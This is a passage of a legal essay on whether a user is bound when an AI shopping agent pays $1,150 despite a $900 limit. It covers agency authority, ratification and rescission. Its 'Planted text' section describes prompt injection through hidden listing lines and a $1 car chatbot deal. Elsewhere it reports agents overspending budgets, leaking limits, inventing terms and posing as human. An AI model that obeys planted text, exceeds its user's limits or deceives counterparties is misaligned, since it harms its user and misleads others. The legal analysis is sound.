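Vague instructions are harder. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning controls. Otherwise the agent must read the words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty to the principal. A court can apply this test to software by asking how a sensible human assistant would have read the same prompt, without deciding whether the software understands anything. Here is how a court would probably read some versions of Dana's prompt.

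| What Dana typed | How a sensible assistant would read it | Does it cover $1,150? |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy this lens for at most $900." | A ceiling | No |
| "Get me this lens, ideally around $900." | A target with a little slack | Probably not, at 28 percent over |
| "Get me this lens. They go for about $900." | A remark about the market | Arguable, and a careful assistant would ask |
| "Get me this lens." | Permission to pay an ordinary price | Yes, if $1,150 is an ordinary price |
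| "I need this lens by Saturday, whatever it costs." | The lens matters more than the price | Yes |

The first prompt doesn't give the program implied authority to pay more than $900. Implied authority fills gaps in an instruction, and Dana left no gap about the price. Lee could argue that the authority is implied even here, because Dana's objective was to get the lens and Lee wouldn't sell it for less. But Dana's objective was to get a lens for $900 or less, and if nobody would sell at that price, the program was supposed to report back.

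A prompt that doesn't mention price leaves the program to decide how much to spend. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. They note that after an outbreak of bird flu, a program has to weigh the higher price against not buying a staple, and the right choice isn't obvious. Stern and Greenwood also expect programs to overstep by filling in what their users left out. Dana's instruction was clear, however, so the program had no actual authority to pay $1,150.

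### What Lee could rely on if Dana were visible

Apparent authority can bind a principal even if the AI had no instruction to make the deal, because it depends on what the counterparty saw. Suppose the program had introduced itself as "Dana's shopping assistant". Under section 2.03, Lee would have to reasonably believe that the program had authority, and that belief would have to be traceable to a manifestation by Dana, meaning words or conduct.

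DeMott, in *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* (2014), explains that the 2006 Restatement counts putting someone in a position that customarily carries a certain authority as a manifestation, even without a statement. The drafters of the first Restatement had argued about this in August 1928, using the case of a grocery manager whose employer had secretly forbidden the manager to buy sugar. Floyd Mechem, who led the drafting, thought the employer would not have to pay a sugar seller, but Warren Seavey, who later took over from him, disagreed. Today the employer would normally have to pay, since store managers buy groceries and the seller could not know about the ban.

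Dana never gave the program a job title that sellers would recognize. Lee would have to rely on the access Dana gave it.

A message from Dana's marketplace account shows that the program has some link to Dana, but not what Dana allowed it to do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that the technical protocols AI agents use can establish that a program had permission to act on a system, but not the legal authority behind the act. Still, if the marketplace labeled the program as Dana's assistant because Dana had turned that feature on, Lee could fairly infer that Dana let it shop, and probably that it could agree to an ordinary price.

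**A payment card.** Lee can infer nothing from Dana's decision to hand over a card unless Lee learns of it. Payment law may treat Dana more harshly. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), the federal limit on consumers' liability for unauthorized electronic payments may not apply when a consumer gives a card or credentials to another person who then makes purchases the consumer did not intend. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for an AI agent that goes beyond what its user wanted. For credit cards, Goodwin explains, a payment counts as authorized if whoever started it had actual, implied or apparent authority, though the cardholder can dispute goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed. Lee has not been paid, and these rules mainly determine whether Dana gets money back from a bank, not whether Dana owes Lee.

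In *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Recovery Express, Inc.* (2006), Albert Arillotta emailed CSX from a Recovery Express address, offering to buy old railcars for scrap. He did not work for Recovery. He was a partner in another business that shared its offices and, apparently, its email service. CSX released the railcars, sent invoices for $115,757.36, and received a check that bounced. It sued Recovery and lost. Judge Young of the federal trial court in Massachusetts reasoned that if a company email address were enough to show authority, a night watchman who had one could sign the same contracts as the president. He compared the address to business cards and letterhead, and cited a New York case in which a company credit card, together with business cards and appearances in the company's advertisements, had not created apparent authority.

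A Texas appeals court reached the opposite result in *PanAmerican Operating v. Maud Smith Estate*. The company had let an independent contractor use its email, address and phone line, and the contractor negotiated an oil and gas lease, according to HuffPost's *An Email Account Creates the Appearance of Employment*. The case differed from *CSX* because the company knew about the negotiations and did nothing to disclaim them, internetcases reports. A camera shop that watches its AI agent bargain from the shop's address is in much the same position, but Dana saw the chat only after it was over.

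Lee couldn't prove the program's authority with its own words alone, even if it had written "Dana lets me go up to $1,200". Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency*, apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". However, this rule assumes that the agent and the principal are different people. A court that considers the program a tool would have to treat the sentence as Dana's own false statement to Lee, which would put Lee in a much stronger position.

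Lee's belief would also have to be reasonable. Judge Young thought CSX should have been more suspicious of an unsolicited, badly written email that arrived late on a Friday. Nothing about the $1,150 price should have alarmed Lee, who named it, but it should have if a notice beside the chat had said that purchases above $900 needed Dana's approval. DeMott criticizes a 2000 Indiana decision, *Menard v. Dage-MTI*, that held a company to its president's deal even though the other side knew that comparable deals had needed the board's approval. In DeMott's view, someone with notice that an agent lacks authority cannot reasonably believe that the agent has it.

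Unlike section 2.03, the Ninth Circuit's instruction requires the counterparty to have relied on the appearance to its detriment. Lee has not shipped the lens, so under the instruction Lee would need to show some other harm, such as having turned away another buyer.

### When the counterparty sees only one party

In the real chat, Lee thought "Sam" was buying for "Sam", so apparent authority fails however generous the price or the platform's labels.

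DeMott and Mik disagree about how far this problem reaches. DeMott does not regard AI agents as agents in law, but thinks apparent authority could supply "anchor points for liability" when someone holds out a tool in dealings with others. Mik sees the appeal, because a counterparty can't know what instructions the software received or whether it followed them. But Mik objects that people may see only one party, as they do with a company's chatbot, and so may not believe they are dealing with an agent. Such a belief is even harder to find when the software runs out of sight or when two programs deal with each other. Mik adds that the doctrine may be redundant, since the user of a tool is liable without it.

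On Lee's facts, Mik's point about perception is decisive. It is weaker when a program identifies itself as "Dana's assistant", because the counterparty then sees two parties and DeMott's approach works well. The redundancy objection assumes that a user answers for everything the tool produces, which is what Dana denies. If a court hesitated to accept that assumption, Lee would want a rule about authority to fall back on.

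### Rules for a principal nobody saw

Estoppel, which stops people from denying something they led others to believe, fails for the same reason as apparent authority, because Lee did not believe the purchase was on Dana's account. Under section 2.05, a person who made no manifestation of authority can still be liable to someone who justifiably changes position because they believe a deal is on that person's account. The person must have caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or known about it and failed to correct it. Lee could call Dana careless for using software with a record of overspending, but that would not make Dana liable under section 2.05 without the required belief. Blycha and colleagues argue, in discussing negligence, that a deployer ought to know about this kind of overreach from published incidents.

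The first paragraph of section 2.06 doesn't help Lee either, because Dana found out too late to give a warning. Lee's best chance is the second paragraph, under which an undisclosed principal cannot rely on instructions that limit the agent's authority to less than a counterparty would reasonably have believed it to be if the principal had been disclosed. A court therefore has to ask how much authority Lee would reasonably have assumed the agent had if Lee had known it was acting for Dana.

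This rule comes from *Watteau v. Fenwick* (1893). Brewers took over a beerhouse in Stockton-on-Tees and kept its former owner, Humble, as manager, with his name still over the door. They allowed him to buy only bottled ales and mineral waters, but over some years he also bought cigars and Bovril, a beef extract, on credit from a supplier who had never heard of the brewers. When the supplier discovered them and sued, their lawyer argued that they had never held Humble out as their agent. The court made them pay. Mr. Justice Wills held that a principal is liable for acts within the authority usually given to that kind of agent, even if the principal has privately limited that authority. Otherwise, he reasoned, a secret limit would defeat the claim of every seller who discovered a hidden principal afterwards.

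Few English decisions have drawn more criticism, which Rogers collects in *A Case harshly treated?* (2004). Critics say the court stretched an analogy with partnership law and overlooked an 1883 case that supported the opposite result. In 1984 Lord Justice Bingham wrote that he would be "extremely wary of applying this doctrine, if it exists". In 1990 a Canadian appeal judge found it astonishing that the case still had any influence, and held that it was not the law of his province. When Rogers wrote, English courts had not overruled it but had mostly avoided it.

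Rogers thinks the result was right even if the reasoning was poor, and cites two defenders of it. Andrew Tettenborn argues that the brewers made Humble look like the owner and should be held responsible for that. George Cohen worries that if the brewers had won, hidden principals could hire agents with no money and collude with them, disowning the agents' contracts as unauthorized and quietly sharing the goods. This worry is stronger for software, which never has any money, but it doesn't apply to Dana, who has received no lens and doesn't want one at this price.

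In 1928, American drafters considered a grocery store run in the manager's own name, with a secret ban on buying sugar. All the advisers agreed that the hidden owner should pay, but they gave different reasons. The 1958 Restatement put such cases under the broad heading of "inherent agency power". DeMott explains that the 2006 version dropped that doctrine, partly because it could bind a principal even to someone who knew the agent lacked authority. Its replacement, section 2.06(2), is narrower and protects what counterparties reasonably expect because of the arrangement the principal set up.

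Dana would answer that Humble ran a business for years, in a job with a familiar range of purchases, while "Sam" was buying one lens. Even if Lee had known that "Sam" was buying for Dana, Lee would have had only the program's word for how much Dana allowed it to spend. Lee would answer that people who send someone to haggle usually let them agree to an ordinary price. Lee probably has the better argument if lenses like this sell for about $1,150. But *Watteau* is the best known of what DeMott calls a small number of cases, and a court would have to extend the rule from a manager to an agent making a single purchase, and from a person to a program.

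### If the program is a tool

Under the tool theory, the AI needs no authority because it is a tool, so Dana owes $1,150 unless Lee knew or should have known that something was wrong.

The open-offer theory, which the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin attributes to a commentator named Oliver, also leads to the same result. Under this theory, a person who sets up an AI program to make contracts is, by doing so, offering to deal on whatever terms it proposes. Courts then never have to work out what the program believed or intended. However, the theory has the same weakness as apparent authority. Oliver says that setting up the program clearly communicates the offer, but it communicated nothing to Lee, who didn't know there was a program.

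The strongest reason for making Dana pay is Dalley's argument, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, that whoever chooses to act through an agent should bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice. This reason applies regardless of what Lee saw. Overspending by software is foreseeable. Gilbert + Tobin describe a study in which AI agents shopping for a phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum about 10 percent of the time, and closer to 20 percent when the budget was mid-range. Newer programs may do better, but the risk is known. Dalley's principle is harsh on careful users, since it treats Dana, who typed a clear limit, much like someone who typed none.

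A court that follows the tool theory will, with one exception, give little weight to why the program went over the limit. The reason matters more under the rules on authority.

### A misread instruction

Suppose Dana had typed only that such lenses go for about $900. If a sensible assistant could have read that as a remark about the market, the program had actual authority. Dana bears the $250 on either theory. This answer is firm, because principals have always carried the risk of their own unclear orders.

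Even though Dana set a clear ceiling, the tool theory makes Dana liable for the $250 excess. Under agency rules, Lee would have to rely on section 2.06(2) to hold Dana liable for it. Dana is probably liable either way, but the argument under agency rules is strained.

The case could be harder if the program leaked its limit. In the phone study, buyers' programs routinely revealed their private budgets despite instructions to keep them secret. Suppose "Sam" had told Lee early on, "I can't go above $900." Dana would say that Lee then knew about the limit. Lee would reply that buyers often say this and then pay more, so "Deal" at $1,150 only showed that the buyer had been bluffing. Lee's reading is more natural as long as "Sam" seems to be the buyer. It would be much weaker if the program had said that its client had forbidden it to go higher.

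### An invented term

Programs also invent terms. Suppose Lee had asked for $900 and the program had offered another $250 if Lee shipped the lens that night, although Dana had said nothing about speed. The total is again $1,150. The bonus takes the price over the ceiling, so the program had no actual authority to offer it. But buyers sometimes pay extra for speed, and a seller could reasonably believe the offer was authorized. Dana probably bears the $250 here too, but this is somewhat less certain because a court must also find that the term was ordinary enough for a seller to believe.

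The answer is different for more unusual terms. H2O gives the example of an agent hired to buy first-edition gaming books. The agent signs a contract in which the seller has slipped a clause sending the buyer's old claims about childhood bullying to arbitration. The agent's authority to buy books did not include signing away unrelated rights. The example follows a 2018 case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, in which a tax and estate-planning attorney signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form, and the court held that the attorney lacked authority. If Dana's program accepted a clause like that, Dana would probably not be bound by it under agency rules. Under the tool theory, Dana would have to argue that no reasonable seller could have thought the buyer meant to accept it.

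Businesses are more exposed than Dana when their software invents a term. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a customer-service chatbot that made up a discount. The customer paid a deposit on a large order and entered the discount code, and the owner refunded the deposit and canceled the order. Under the rules on apparent authority, whether the customer could have insisted on the discount depends on what the business's conduct led customers to believe. That conduct includes putting a chatbot on an official service channel, where customers can see it.

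### Planted text

Software can also exceed a limit because somebody tricked it. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* describes the technique, called prompt injection. A sentence on a web page that looks odd but harmless to a person can work as a command to an AI agent reading the page for its user.

Suppose Lee had used a hidden line in the listing to tell shopping programs that their spending limit was now $1,200. Lee could not then claim a reasonable belief that the buyer had agreed to $1,150, because Lee got that agreement by bypassing the buyer. Apparent authority and section 2.06(2) both require such a belief, so neither would bind the buyer. The tool theory has an exception here, because the objective test doesn't protect someone who knows that the other side means something different. There is therefore no sale and Lee cannot collect the $1,150, which is the firmest answer of all.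 By the same reasoning, the user could not enforce the deal in a widely shared chat that Gilbert + Tobin recount, in which the user talked a General Motors dealer's chatbot into selling a new car for $1.

Persuasion is different from planting commands. If Lee truthfully wrote that another buyer was coming at six, the program agreed to pay more through ordinary bargaining, and Dana is responsible for the excess. A useful test is whether the words would have worked on a human buyer who could see them.

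The hardest case is when an outsider planted the text. Suppose a stranger had put a line on a review site telling shopping programs to accept any seller's price, and Lee knew nothing about it. The program had no actual authority to exceed Dana's limit, since a stranger's words are not Dana's manifestations. A human agent who raised the limit after a phone call from somebody imitating Dana would also lack actual authority. But section 2.06(2) concerns only whether Dana may rely on the limit, and the reason the program exceeded it makes no difference to Lee, so an innocent seller is in the same position as Lee was before.

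Dana's better argument is that the acceptance was never Dana's act, just as it would not be if a hacker had taken over the account. The comparison is imperfect because Dana's own program sent the messages while carrying out Dana's errand, after reading a page it had looked for. The Regulatory Review warns that attackers could redirect AI agents against their own users, so the risk is known, and under Dalley's principle the person who sent the program out is responsible for that risk. Dana probably bears the $250, but this is the least certain of the answers. The Arkansas shop owner whose manager sold the hides and ran off was also a victim of fraud, and still had to deliver them. But that owner had put the manager behind the counter for customers to see, while Lee never saw anything of Dana's.

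## When the user accepts the deal afterwards

Even if the agent had no authority to buy the lens, Dana could still owe the $1,150 by accepting the deal later. If the market price of such lenses rose to $1,300 the next day, Dana might decide to approve the purchase. Or Dana might say nothing, take delivery and start using the lens. Agency law handles both situations through ratification. The Restatement, as quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018), defines ratification as the affirmance of "a prior act done by another".

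### What ratification requires

Suppose first that Sam is a human friend who went over the $900 limit. Under section 4.01, Dana ratifies the deal by showing assent, either in words or through conduct that makes it reasonable to assume assent. A message to Sam saying "Fine, keep it" is enough, even if Lee never hears about it. According to DeMott's *Ratification*, American, English and French law can all give effect to a ratification that the principal never communicated, while German law requires the principal to tell either the agent or the counterparty.

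Silence alone is not assent, even if the principal knows all the facts. It can become assent if past dealings gave the counterparty reason to read it that way, or if the principal keeps what the agent obtained. Ambiguous conduct may not be enough to ratify a deal. DeMott gives the example of *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by accepting the fund's payment, but the court would not assume so without looking further into the facts. By the same reasoning, Dana would not clearly ratify the purchase by accepting a credit from the provider for the program's mistake.

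Dana must also know the material facts. Under section 4.06, a ratification does not bind a person who lacked that knowledge and didn't realize it. The price is material, so "Great, you got it!" does not commit Dana to $1,150 if Dana hasn't seen the price.

Under Section 4.07, a person must ratify all of a deal or none of it. Dana cannot keep the lens and pay $900. Dana also cannot accept the sale but disown any false statements Sam made to get it.

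Under section 4.04, Dana must have legal capacity when ratifying. Section 4.05 bars a ratification that comes too late to be fair to the counterparty, such as one made after Lee has announced a withdrawal. If Dana ratifies in time, the ratification generally takes effect from the moment Sam wrote "Deal", under section 4.02. Section 4.08 covers a principal who only appears to have ratified. If Dana tells Lee that the money is coming and Lee turns away another buyer, a court may stop Dana from denying the ratification.

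The limits on timing exist because, as DeMott points out, the power to ratify works like a free option. Dana can wait, then approve the deal if the price of the lens rises to $1,300 or reject it if the price falls to $900. American law partly addresses this by letting the counterparty withdraw at any point before the principal ratifies. German law lets the counterparty demand a decision and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. Neither right helps Lee much, because Lee thinks Sam has already bought the lens and therefore sees no reason to withdraw or demand a decision.

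### The difficulty of ratifying what a tool did

Under section 4.03, a person may ratify an act only if the actor "acted or purported to act as an agent" on that person's behalf. A tool does not act as an agent, and "Sam" never claimed to be one. The definition of ratification raises the same problem, because it covers an act done "by another" and a tool is not another person.

Courts have enforced this requirement against human businesses. In *Kristensen v Credit Payment Servs Inc* (2018), Flemming Kristensen received an unlawful advertising text from a company called AC Referral. He sued three lenders and two marketing firms, claiming that they had ratified the text. The Ninth Circuit held that four of the five could not have ratified it, because AC Referral was not their agent and had not claimed to be. Read literally, the rule also excludes a program, though the judges were not considering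 software.

Dana's later acceptance often will not matter. If the program is a tool and "Deal" was Dana's own act, Dana is already bound and there is nothing to ratify. Acceptance matters when a court calls the program a tool but declines to attribute a particular message to Dana, perhaps because a stranger's planted text produced it. Dana may then want the lens, or may already be using it, but ratification, the usual doctrine for making the purchase binding, does not fit.

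Recent writing on AI agents tends to skip this difficulty. In June 2026, Frankfurt Kurnit described ratification under section 4.01 as relevant to AI agents without discussing section 4.03. In *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*, Harshita Singh Patel (2026) considers an AI agent that buys shares without permission. Patel suggests that a user who knows of the purchase and takes the benefit might ratify it under the Indian Contract Act, but worries that businesses could not tell whether they had a deal until the user decided.

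No court appears to have ruled yet on whether someone ratified what an AI agent did. One reason may be that people who accept their software's mistakes have nothing to litigate. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices, and the owner honored them.

A court that wanted to bind Dana could read section 4.03 broadly and treat the program as an agent only for ratification. A program's inability to consent is a serious objection to calling it an agent, but it matters less here because ratification depends on the principal's consent, which Dana can give.

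A user can also accept the deal by keeping its benefit. Under section 2310 of the California Civil Code, a person can ratify an act by "accepting or retaining the benefit of the act, with notice thereof". The section is part of California's law of agency, but that phrase does not depend on who performed the act.

Ordinary contract law offers a third way to bind Dana, which does not require an agent. If "Deal" was not Dana's acceptance, Lee was still offering the lens for $1,150 when it arrived. A buyer who knows the price and uses the lens accepts that offer by conduct. Dana would then have received and accepted the goods, so Dana could no longer use the lack of a signature as a defense under section 2-201.

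A new contract binds the parties only from the day Dana accepts, whereas ratification binds them from the time of the chat. Suppose Lee had promised to ship that night but waited a week. If Dana ratifies, the delay was a breach of contract, but if she instead makes a new contract when the lens arrives, Lee had no obligation during that week.

Sometimes a party wants to ratify an act only to get the earlier date. In *Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Taylor Clark Leisure Plc* (2018), Taylor Clark had missed the deadline of March 31, 2009 for reclaiming overpaid tax. Carlton, a former member of its corporate group, had filed claims for the same tax in 2007. Taylor Clark argued that it had ratified those claims and so had met the deadline. The UK Supreme Court rejected the argument because Carlton had filed the claims for its own benefit and had not purported to be Taylor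 Clark's agent.

The date also matters if Lee withdraws before Dana agrees. In the United States, withdrawal prevents both ratification and a fresh contract. English law differs if the agent named the principal. If the program had written "I'm buying this for Dana", and an English court treated it as an agent, Dana's later ratification would bind Lee despite the withdrawal. Under the fresh-contract approach, Lee could keep the lens.

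### Whether a hidden buyer can ratify

In the actual chat "Sam" named nobody, and English law does not allow ratification in that case, even when the agent is human. The leading case, *Keighley, Maxsted and Co v Durant* (1901), has facts very close to Dana's. According to Chest of Books' *Story Case*, the company authorized Roberts, a corn merchant, to buy wheat for himself and the company jointly at a set price. Roberts could not get it at that price, so he bought from Durant at a higher one. He did so in his own name and did not mention the company, though he privately meant the purchase to be joint. The company approved the next day. When Durant offered delivery, the company and Roberts both refused the wheat, and Durant sued the company.

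The House of Lords ruled for the company. Lord Macnaghten, quoted by LegalGuide.ie, reasoned that "civil obligations are not to be created by or founded upon undisclosed intentions". Lord Shand worried about "an intention locked up in the mind of the contractor". Roberts could have decided afterwards whether the wheat was his alone or partly the company's, and nobody could have checked. The High Court of Australia applied the decision in 1907 and required owners who relied on ratification to show that their agent had professed to act for them on the whole bargain.

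American law used to have a similar restriction. The 1958 Restatement allowed ratification only where the actor had purported to be an agent, but the 2006 version also allows it where the actor was an agent but did not say so. The official comment says ratifying is a choice that an undisclosed principal "should be free to make". DeMott adds that undisclosed principals who gave actual authority already create rights and duties the counterparty did not expect, so ratification does not expose the counterparty to a new kind of surprise.

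The American rule is better for sellers in Lee's position. *Keighley* was supposed to stop people from creating obligations in secret, yet the person who lost was Durant, the seller, who hadn't known about the company. The company had approved the purchase and then backed out. In the United States, according to DeMott, the counterparty is almost always the one who relies on ratification, so a rule against it mostly protects hidden buyers.

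Lord Shand's objection is also weaker for software. Unlike Roberts, "Sam" could not decide to keep the goods, and the provider's log would show whom it was acting for from the start. Lord Macnaghten's objection still applies, because Lee could not see the log. In *Taylor Clark*, the UK Supreme Court called the failure to purport to act as an agent "fatal" to ratification, so an English judge is unlikely to make an exception for a program.

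Some American courts may also hesitate to let Dana ratify the deal. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, still refers to someone "purporting to act as the principal's agent". A jury that took those words literally would have to find that Dana could not ratify.

An English seller may still be able to rely on estoppel. In *Spiro v Lintern* (1973), a wife agreed to sell her husband's house without his authority. The husband let the buyer keep believing the contract was binding and spend money on an architect and a builder. He could not ratify the contract because he was an undisclosed principal, but the Court of Appeal held that his silence prevented him from denying the sale, according to isurv's *Spiro v Lintern*. Dana would run a similar risk by reading the chat log in the evening and saying nothing while Lee paid to pack and ship the lens.

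### Three weeks with the lens

Suppose Dana did not read the log that evening, and Lee shipped the lens before being paid. The lens arrives on day 1 and Dana starts using it. Dana has not yet ratified the deal, because Dana assumes the program stayed within $900.

On day 2, Dana reads a notice in the app that shows the price. Dana now knows enough to accept the deal, but has not accepted it just by reading the notice. Dana can still object and offer to send the lens back. No rule sets how many days Dana has to do so, but a court would probably allow a weekend to decide.

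Instead, Dana keeps taking pictures with the lens and doesn't object until day 21, which is too late. Someone who uses a thing for nearly three weeks, knowing its price, appears to have bought it. An American court that accepted ratification would hold Dana to $1,150 from the date of the chat. An English court would probably reach the same price by finding a new contract, formed a few days after the notice.

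### The unopened notice

Now suppose Dana uses the lens in the same way but never opens the notice, and learns the price only on day 21, when Lee asks for the money.

The Ninth Circuit's model instruction requires the principal to have made "a conscious and affirmative decision" with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Dana has not ratified the deal under that wording. But the same court's decisions do not always let a principal rely on ignorance. In *Kristensen*, one marketing firm that had an agency relationship with AC Referral was not liable because it neither knew of the violation nor had information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

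*Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds* (2019) reached the opposite result. The court held that the company knew enough about its debt collectors' unlawful calls that it had to investigate further. A jury could therefore find that it had ratified the calls through willful ignorance, according to Proskauer's *A Radical Change to Ratification*. Both cases arose under a federal statute on calls and texts, so a state court hearing a dispute over a lens could find them persuasive but would not have to follow them.

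Section 4.06 supports a similar distinction because it protects people who don't realize that they lack a material fact. A buyer who says "I don't care what it cost, I'm keeping it" has accepted the risk of not knowing. Dana hasn't accepted that risk, having set a $900 limit and reasonably believing that the price was no higher. Ignoring a routine notice is consistent with that belief, but ignoring a warning is not. The table applies this approach to several versions of day 2, assuming that Dana keeps using the lens.

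| What happened before day 21 | Has Dana probably ratified? |
|---|---|
| Dana saw a preview reading "Lens bought for $1,150" but did not open the notice | Yes, because the preview gave the price |
| Dana saw a preview reading "Purchase exceeded your limit" but did not open the notice | Yes, because Dana knew something was wrong and chose not to look |
| Dana saw a preview reading "Your purchase is complete" | No, because it fits a purchase within the limit |
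| The price appeared only in a log that Dana had never opened | No, unless Dana had other reasons for suspicion |
| Dana had turned off notices after the program overspent twice | Probably, because Dana knew the limit was unreliable |

Stern and Greenwood go further, arguing that a customer who has the opportunity to correct an AI agent's error and does not use it has arguably adopted the transaction. This is persuasive if the customer saw the error. But an unopened log gives Dana only an opportunity to find out about the error, and section 4.06 requires more than that.

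If Dana has not ratified the deal by day 21, Dana still can't keep the lens for free. Dana must now decide whether to accept the deal, and continuing to use the lens would count as acceptance. Dana might also owe Lee something for three weeks of wear.

Under these rules, users can benefit from not reading their notices. A user who reads every notice has to choose on day 2, while one who reads none can try the lens for three weeks and watch the market before choosing. The rule on willful ignorance removes that advantage only if something alerted the user, so a user who wants to delay the choice has a reason to avoid alerts.

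In *Agentic...Zombies?*, Hoffman describes a hypothetical company whose purchasing software completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, the software accepts a clause requiring the company to cover some of its suppliers' losses. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. Hoffman, who developed the example with Bridget McCormack, the head of the American Arbitration Association, thinks that the company ratifies terms it never saw by taking the goods, and that the rule against willful blindness weakens its defense that it didn't know about them.

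That conclusion is too hasty if the staff had good reason to trust the settings, since they would then be as unaware of the gap as Dana was. But a company that lets software make 12,000 contracts without anyone reading even a sample can hardly believe it knows what they contain. Dana, by contrast, let a program make one purchase, and set a limit on it.

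## When a hidden AI is a ground for undoing the deal

Even if a court holds Dana to the $1,150 price, one side may be able to cancel. Lee might object after finding out that "Sam" was software, and Dana still doesn't want to pay more than $900. American courts take most of the rules on canceling from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981), published by the same institute as the Restatement of Agency.

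### Whether Lee can cancel

Lee wants the money. Suppose another buyer offers $1,300 the next morning, and Lee learns the same day that "Sam" was a program.

Under section 164 of the Contracts Restatement, Lee can cancel if a fraudulent or material misrepresentation led Lee to agree and Lee was justified in relying on it. A misrepresentation is any assertion that doesn't match the facts, even if it was made honestly. Under section 162, it is fraudulent if the person making it means to win the other side's agreement and knows it is false or has no basis for it. It is material if it would likely persuade a reasonable person to agree, or if the person making it knows it would likely persuade the other side.

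Lee should focus on proving materiality. Lee would struggle to prove that Dana set out to deceive anyone, because Dana never told the program to pose as a human and didn't see the chat until the evening. According to a contracts lecture on Amara, someone who wants to cancel over a careless or innocent misstatement has to prove that it was material.

#### Silence

Lee has a weak case for undoing the deal if the program merely kept silent about being an AI. In *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank* (1942), a bank sold a house without mentioning termites that it knew about. Massachusetts's highest court rejected the buyer's claim because the two sides had dealt at arm's length. The judges reasoned that if the bank were liable, every seller who kept quiet about a serious defect that the buyer had missed would be too.

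Section 161 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts treats silence as a false statement if someone knows that the other side is mistaken about a basic assumption of the deal, and if keeping quiet falls short of good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing. It also covers three situations that don't fit a chat between strangers: silence about an earlier statement that needs correcting, about a document the other side has misread, or within a relationship of trust.

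In *Hill v. Jones* (1986), the buyers also complained about termites. The Arizona Court of Appeals sent their case to trial, holding that home sellers must disclose what they know if it materially affects the value and the buyer can't readily see it. A California court extended the idea to a house where a woman and her four children had been murdered, in *Reed v. King*, reproduced in Raritan Valley Community College's *Real Assent*. The buyer said she had paid $76,000 for a house worth only $65,000 because of its past, and the court let her sue if she could prove the effect on its value.

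In *Stambovsky v. Ackley* (1991), the seller had told the press, but not the buyer, that her house was haunted. The New York court denied the buyer damages but let him cancel, because a court of equity won't force a buyer to complete a purchase when the seller has hidden a material fact.

All of these cases are about the value of what a buyer received. Lee is a seller who will receive $1,150, which is worth the same whether a person or a program typed the messages. The law also gives buyers more freedom than sellers to keep quiet. In one of the Restatement's examples, a buyer who knows from government surveys that some land contains valuable minerals may buy it without telling the owner. If that is allowed, Dana can probably keep quiet about using software to write the messages. Section 161 also requires the silent party to know of the other's mistake, and Dana had not read the chat.

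#### A false name

The seller has a slightly stronger case for undoing the deal if the program calls itself "Sam." People use nicknames online and companies give human names to their software, so a reasonable seller wouldn't conclude from a first name alone that a person is typing. The name matters more if the program also makes remarks such as "I've wanted one of these since my last trip."

A judge could treat the AI's overall imitation of a human as concealment. Under section 160, an act meant to keep the other side from learning a fact counts as an assertion that the fact doesn't exist. Another lecture on Amara gives the example of a home seller who moves heavy furniture over termite damage. A provider would be doing something similar if it designed its program to make typing errors so that people would take it for human. Choosing a default display name is much less similar to what the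 seller did.

Lee might be able to cancel even if the provider did this without Dana's knowledge. When the misrepresentation comes from someone outside the contract, section 164 protects the other party only if that party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the misrepresentation, and has given value or materially relied on the deal. Dana has not paid or otherwise relied on the purchase.

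#### A lie in answer to a question

Lee has a much better case if Lee asked "Are you human?" and the program answered "Yes." According to Snell & Wilmer's *Seller Liability for Disclosures (or Non-Disclosures), Part 2*, an Arizona appeals court explained in 2014 that a person who gives a deliberately misleading answer to a question about a material fact commits fraud, even if they had no duty to volunteer the fact. By that rule, a misleading reply such as "Haha, last time I checked!" would be no safer than "Yes."

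Lee must still show that the answer influenced the sale, because a misrepresentation has to contribute substantially to the decision to agree. A seller who refuses on principle to deal with bots can show that an honest answer would have ended the chat. But if the seller asked because bots on the site are often scams, the worry was about payment, and the seller has little to complain about once the money arrives.

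#### A fixed price and a favor

What Lee gave up largely determines whether it mattered that "Sam" was software. If Lee had listed the lens at a fixed $1,150 and "Sam" had paid that price, Lee would have made the same sale to anyone.

Now suppose the program had falsely claimed that thieves took its camera a week before its sister's wedding, and Lee felt sorry for "Sam" and sold the lens for $850. The $300 reduction is good evidence that the story persuaded Lee to lower the price. Lee could cancel the sale on these facts even if a human buyer had made up the story.

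The outcome is less clear when there is no story. Suppose Lee takes $300 off because "Sam" is friendly and seems to be a beginner. Lee would argue that people do favors for other people that they would not do for a program. Dana would answer that charm has always been part of bargaining, and that the favor did reach a person, since Dana saved the $300. Lee's argument is stronger if the chat shows that Lee lowered the price out of sympathy, because the beginner Lee wanted to help did not exist. But a court would have to infer a false statement from the tone of the chat, which many judges would hesitate to do.

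| What the program did | Can Lee cancel a sale at the full asking price? | Can Lee cancel after cutting the price for "Sam"? |
|---|---|---|
| Said nothing about itself | No | Probably not |
| Used the name "Sam" and chatted like a person | Probably not | Arguable, if the chat shows that sympathy lowered the price |
| Answered "Yes" to "Are you human?" | Only if a "No" would have ended the deal | Probably |
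| Invented a stolen camera and a wedding | Probably not, because the story changed nothing | Yes |

If Lee canceled, Lee would get the lens back and have to return the $850. Canceling would not raise the price to $1,150. Lee also has to act promptly, because a seller who learns the truth and then ships the lens anyway has chosen to keep the contract.

### Whether Dana can cancel because the program erred

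Dana's complaint is that Dana made a mistake and Lee did not, which lawyers call a unilateral mistake. Under section 153 of the Contracts Restatement, Dana would have to show four things:

1. When the contract was made, Dana was mistaken about a basic assumption behind it.
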